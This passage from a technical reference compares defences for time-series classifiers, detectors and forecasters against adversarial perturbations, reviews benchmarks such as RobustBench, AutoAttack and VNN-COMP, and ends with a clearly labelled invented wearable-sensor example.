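| CASLCNet | Correct label | Limited change to each reading | Fixed attacks | Network, one recording |
| Detector for energy forecasts | Flag on altered inputs | Limited change to each reading | Fixed attacks | Forecaster and detector, one series |

### Where three labels lose information

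A three-label scheme would class five of the nine rows as provable because each relies on a proof. Only the battery estimator's proof guarantees an output close to the truth for every covered alteration. The self-ensemble may keep a wrong label, and the conformal forecaster offers no protection against an attacker. The proofs also differ in certainty, because the self-ensemble's certificates depend on random samples and the battery estimator's do not.

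The word "detector" covers both the DTW-certified system, which looks for unusual events and has a proof, and the energy-forecast detector, which looks for attacks and has no proof.

Some defences need two labels. A smoothed classifier that rejects every window with a small certified radius should be labelled both provable and detection-only, because it has a proof, but the proof guarantees either a correct prediction or a rejection.

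The label "empirical" covers evidence of very different quality. Fink and colleagues took the main noise limits for the CERN classifier from fluctuations in ordinary recordings and ran the attack through the deployed preprocessing, so a failure in their test could plausibly occur in operation. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (2022) instead tests the RO-TS training method against FGSM, PGD and random Gaussian noise. Resistance to random noise is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence of resistance to attackers, who choose perturbations to cause errors.

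The third question alone is not enough to rank the defences, because a proof may cover only tiny alterations. A claim can also be false, so the table records the known faults in two of the proofs.

### What existing standards cover

Researchers who study image classifiers have developed several standards, each covering part of the problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 checklist by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, asks researchers to state a precise threat model, attack the defence with full knowledge of how it works, and check that the attacks behave sensibly. For example, an attack should succeed more often as its limit grows. MorphStrata, the moving-target defence for forecasters, does badly on this check because a larger limit hardly changed its errors under BIM.

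A checklist depends on the defence's own designers to apply it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard for image classifiers and tested the submitted models themselves. Their standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn:

1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
2. a second version of it with a different loss, which rescaling the network's scores doesn't affect
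3. FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that causes an error
4. the Square Attack, which needs no gradients

Each attack runs only on the inputs that survived the earlier ones, so the final figure is the share of inputs that survive all four attacks. An older benchmark, DEEPSEC, reported averages over attacks instead. If three attacks leave 80%, 70% and 20% of windows correctly labelled, the average is 57%, but true robust accuracy is at most 20%.

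Croce and colleagues also flag results that look unreliable and accept stronger attacks from other researchers. An additional attack lowered the accuracy of the top model on an early version of the leaderboard only from 66.58% to 66.56%, so for that kind of model, the standard test was nearly as strong as the best attack then known.

The test is less reliable for other kinds of model, so RobustBench excludes three groups:

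- Classifiers whose gradients are zero, for example because they round their inputs.
- Classifiers with random steps, which make gradients noisy and can give different answers to the same input.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or expensive.

These rules would exclude many of the defences that matter for time series. The second rule would exclude Han's random augmentation, MorphStrata's randomly chosen models and any smoothed classifier that draws fresh noise. The third would exclude Tramèr's construction, which searches for a nearby series that the detector accepts. Detectors would also be excluded, because the leaderboard requires a score for every class and has no way to record a rejection.

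RobustBench also leaves out certified accuracy. Croce and colleagues argue that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness and that attacks usually give a much tighter bound. The choice is reasonable for a leaderboard of models on which standard attacks work well, but a leaderboard without lower bounds can't prove that one model is more robust than another.

Li, Xie and Li's survey, *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, treats certified methods separately from empirical defences. Like the third question above, it distinguishes proofs that hold with certainty from proofs that hold with high probability.

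VNN-COMP, a competition for verification programs, gives every program the same networks and the same properties to prove. A high score therefore shows that a program is good at finding proofs, not that a network is robust. The competition uses standard file formats, ONNX for networks and VNNLIB for properties. Fink and colleagues point out that their whole pipeline can be written in these formats, but that a verifier must still support every preprocessing operation.

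Time series have fewer benchmarks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Time-Series Data* (Siddiqui, Dengel and Ahmed, 2020) compared established defences, but only for L-infinity limits. *TASAR* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustBenchHAR, which uses skeleton recordings of people's movements. It includes seven models, ten attacks and three datasets, but only two defences, so it is more useful for comparing attacks than defences.

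Diao and colleagues studied attackers who can't access or query the target model and must build their alterations on a substitute. How well these attacks worked depended heavily on the choice of substitute. For example, alterations built on the network CTR-GCN transferred better than those built on an older network, ST-GCN. A defence tested with a poor substitute can therefore look robust only because the attack is weak. Researchers reporting results from transferred attacks should name the substitute and ideally test several.

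It is unclear which of these resources are still regularly updated in 2026. Fink and colleagues' 2026 paper refers to VNN-COMP's formats, and the 2026 survey of attacks on time series still recommends AutoAttack and lists RobustBenchHAR, but these mentions don't show that anyone is maintaining the leaderboards or the code. An engineer should check the date of the newest entry before treating a ranking as current.

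### The proposed Temporal AutoAttack

That survey, *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, proposes Temporal AutoAttack, a version of AutoAttack for time series. One of its two PGD attacks would keep its alterations smooth over time, FAB would limit the DTW distance, and the Square Attack would focus on short stretches of the series. Additional attacks would make only changes that are physically plausible for a particular sensor. On a wearable, for instance, the altered acceleration and rotation would have to be consistent with the motion of a rigid body.

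No public implementation seems to exist as of October 2026. Anyone who writes one will first have to choose the perturbation set. As described, the four attacks search different sets, so their combined result is an upper bound on robustness only for a set that contains all of them. If FAB finds a perturbation that is small in DTW distance but outside a certificate's L2 radius, that does not contradict the certificate.

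The survey gives sensible advice on adapting attacks to particular defences. For example, an attack on a detector should also try to avoid being flagged, and an attack on an ensemble should average the gradients of all the members. But the survey also suggests testing whether structured alterations violate a certificate's assumptions, such as Gaussian noise. The defender adds that noise, and the theorem covers every alteration inside the radius, structured or not.

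Temporal AutoAttack would require researchers to report these figures, all with 95% confidence intervals:

- clean accuracy, and the loss compared with an undefended model
- accuracy under the suite's attacks, and the success rate of adaptive attacks
- the certified radius, for certified defences
- the AUC, and the false-positive rate at a detection rate of 95%, for detectors
- training time and the delay for each input

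Several of these need a tighter definition, including attack success rate. The survey defines it as the share of all test inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack. This includes inputs the model already got wrong, so an attack that changes nothing has a 20% success rate against a classifier with 80% clean accuracy. The rate always equals one minus the accuracy under the same attack, so reporting it alongside that accuracy adds no information.

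A single certified radius for a whole defence could be an average, a maximum or a radius at some certified accuracy.

For detectors, it is better to fix the false-positive rate on unaltered data, rather than the detection rate at 95%, and then measure how well each attack performs. A deployed detector must have its threshold before any attack arrives, but finding the threshold that gives 95% detection requires altered inputs, so that threshold depends on the attack. A weak attack is easy to detect, which allows a strict threshold and a low false-positive rate.

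The survey separately proposes a benchmark suite with fixed datasets, preprocessing and limits on alterations. It is also unclear whether these limits apply before or after normalization. For wearables, the suite normalizes the data separately for each person and sensor, and the largest allowed change to each reading ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. If the limits apply after normalization, a limit of 0.1 allows a change of 0.2 m/s² for a person whose readings have a standard deviation of 2 m/s², and 0.4 m/s² for a more active person with a standard deviation of 4 m/s².

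The limits on DTW distance run from 0.5 to 5.0, but their effect depends on the formula used. The survey adds up absolute differences, while Liu and colleagues by default take the square root of the summed squared differences. In the earlier example of a window with one spike, raising all 128 readings by 0.1 gives a DTW distance of 12.8 by the first formula and 1.13 by the second, so a limit of 5.0 forbids this alteration only under the first.

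### What a fair comparison reports

The following list draws on these standards and corrects for their gaps. Like the classification, it is this reference's own proposal.

1. The same data, training and test split and base model for every defence, with no person in both the training set and the test set.
2. The perturbation set in sensor units, with the reason for its limits. A DTW limit also needs its formula and the maximum stretching.
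3. Clean accuracy, with abstentions and rejections counted separately from wrong labels.
4. Certified accuracy as a curve over radii, with the noise level, the number of noisy copies, the failure probability and the share of abstentions.
5. Accuracy under adaptive attack at the same radii, counting only the inputs that survive every attack.
6. For a detector, the share of inputs labelled correctly and the share either labelled correctly or rejected, at a fixed false-positive rate.
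7. Training time, computation per window, and uncertainty across people and repeated training runs.

For a forecaster, item 4 becomes the guaranteed limits on the forecast, and item 5 becomes the largest error the attacks caused, both in the units of the forecast.

**Choosing the radii.** Two test series with different labels can't both count as robust at radius r if they lie less than 2r apart. Some differently labelled test series in the ChlorineConcentration data lie within 0.3 of each other, so the problem begins there at a radius of about 0.15. For each radius r, a comparison should report how many test series have a differently labelled neighbour less than 2r away. Belkhouja and Doppa found that larger perturbations made adversarial training perform much worse, and that they can turn a training series into a member of another class while it keeps its old label.

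Each certified accuracy curve should describe one trained model at one noise level. The best ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues at radii 0.5 and 3.0, for example, came from different classifiers. A curve that joins the best results at each radius would therefore combine several models and show performance that no single one of them achieves.

Readers can use the sampling settings to check the reported radii. With 1,000 copies, noise of σ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.001, no L2 radius can exceed about 0.25, and a DTW radius derived from it can't be larger. Yet Liu and colleagues report a maximum DTW radius of 0.473 at that noise level on the NIPS-TS-WATER data.

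A single certified accuracy is too coarse for anomaly detectors, because a hidden anomaly and a false alarm do different kinds of harm. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by separately counting the anomalies guaranteed to raise an alarm under every alteration up to a given DTW radius and the normal windows guaranteed not to. From these counts they draw one curve for attacks that hide anomalies and another for attacks that cause false alarms.

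**Attacking a system that can reject.** Measuring the two rates in item 6 requires two different attacks. To lower the share labelled correctly or rejected, the attacker must produce a wrong label without triggering the detector, but causing a rejection is enough to lower the share labelled correctly. A researcher who runs only the first attack will overestimate how often the system labels inputs correctly under attack.

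**Estimating uncertainty.** In the benchmark suite that the survey proposes, the UCI activity test set contains data from only five people. Windows from the same person resemble each other, and neighbouring windows share half their readings, so a confidence interval that treats every window as independent will be too narrow. Resampling by person rather than by window gives a more realistic interval, although five people are too few to estimate it precisely.

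### An invented example

The results in this example are invented. An engineer tests three defences for the wearable on 2,000 non-overlapping windows from 40 people who were not in the training data. The attacker may alter a window by an L2 distance of up to 1, 2 or 4 m/s², measured on the raw readings. The largest of these is about 0.35 m/s² per reading when spread evenly over 128 readings.

The three defences use the same network architecture:

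- The certified defence is randomized smoothing with noise of 1.5 m/s², 1,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001. It abstains when the vote is too close.
- The empirical defence is adversarial training.
- The detection-only defence adds a detector to the undefended network. Its threshold flags 1% of unaltered windows.

The engineer runs adaptive attacks against all three defences to find the upper end of each range below. Certificates give the lower end, which is zero for a defence without them.

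| Outcome and defence | Unaltered | Up to 1 m/s² | Up to 2 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label: certified | 88% | 75–84% | 58–73% | 0–33% |
| Correct label: empirical | 91% | 0–81% | 0–50% | 0–40% |
| Correct label: detection-only | 93% | 0–57% | 0–31% | 0–9% |
| Correct label or no answer: certified | 91% | 80–89% | 66–82% | 0–55% |
| Correct label or no answer: empirical | 91% | 0–81% | 0–50% | 0–40% |
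| Correct label or no answer: detection-only | 94% | 0–88% | 0–79% | 0–63% |

The certified defence has two lower bounds because an attacker can make it abstain without exceeding the certified radius. Its certified accuracy at radius 2 m/s² is 66%, the share of windows for which it is guaranteed to give the correct label or abstain. For the device to answer reliably, a window's certified radius must exceed the size of the alteration. With these settings, a margin of 0.4 m/s² gives the device at least a 99.9% chance of answering. The lower bound for correct labels under alterations of up to 2 m/s² is therefore the certified accuracy at radius 2.4 m/s², which is 58%.

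At 4 m/s², both lower bounds are zero. With 1,000 copies and this much noise, no certified radius can exceed about 3.69 m/s².

For alterations of up to 2 m/s², the certified defence labels at least 58% of windows correctly, more than the other two, which label at most 50% and 31% correctly. For alterations of up to 1 m/s², it labels at least 75% correctly, compared with at most 57% for the detection-only defence, but its range overlaps with that of the empirical defence. At 4 m/s², the evidence doesn't prove any order. The attacks suggest that the empirical defence labels the most windows correctly, but a better attack could change that.

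If a missing answer does no harm, the conclusions change. At 2 m/s², the certified defence still beats the empirical one, since it scores at least 66% and the empirical one at most 50%. But it no longer provably beats the detection-only defence, which might label correctly or reject as many as 79% of windows.

A table of headline figures at 2 m/s² could list 79% for the detection-only defence, 66% for the certified one and 50% for the empirical one, but only the certified defence's lead over the empirical one follows from the evidence. The engineer cannot prove whether the empirical or the detection-only defence is more robust at any size of alteration.

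These comparisons describe the 2,000 windows in the test. Sampling error may have made about two of the certificates wrong, which could change a figure by 0.1 percentage points. The figures are less certain for new wearers. If resampling the 40 people gives an interval of 3 points either side of every figure, the certified defence still leads the empirical one at 2 m/s², with at least 55% against at most 53%. The differences of 2 or 3 points in clean accuracy are less certain, and the engineer would need to compare the defences person by person to confirm them.

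She must also consider that the detector would wrongly flag about 675 windows a day and that the certified defence would run its network about 780 times a second. If the wearable's battery can't support that many runs, she can't use the certified defence on the device, even though it is the only one of the three with a proven lead.
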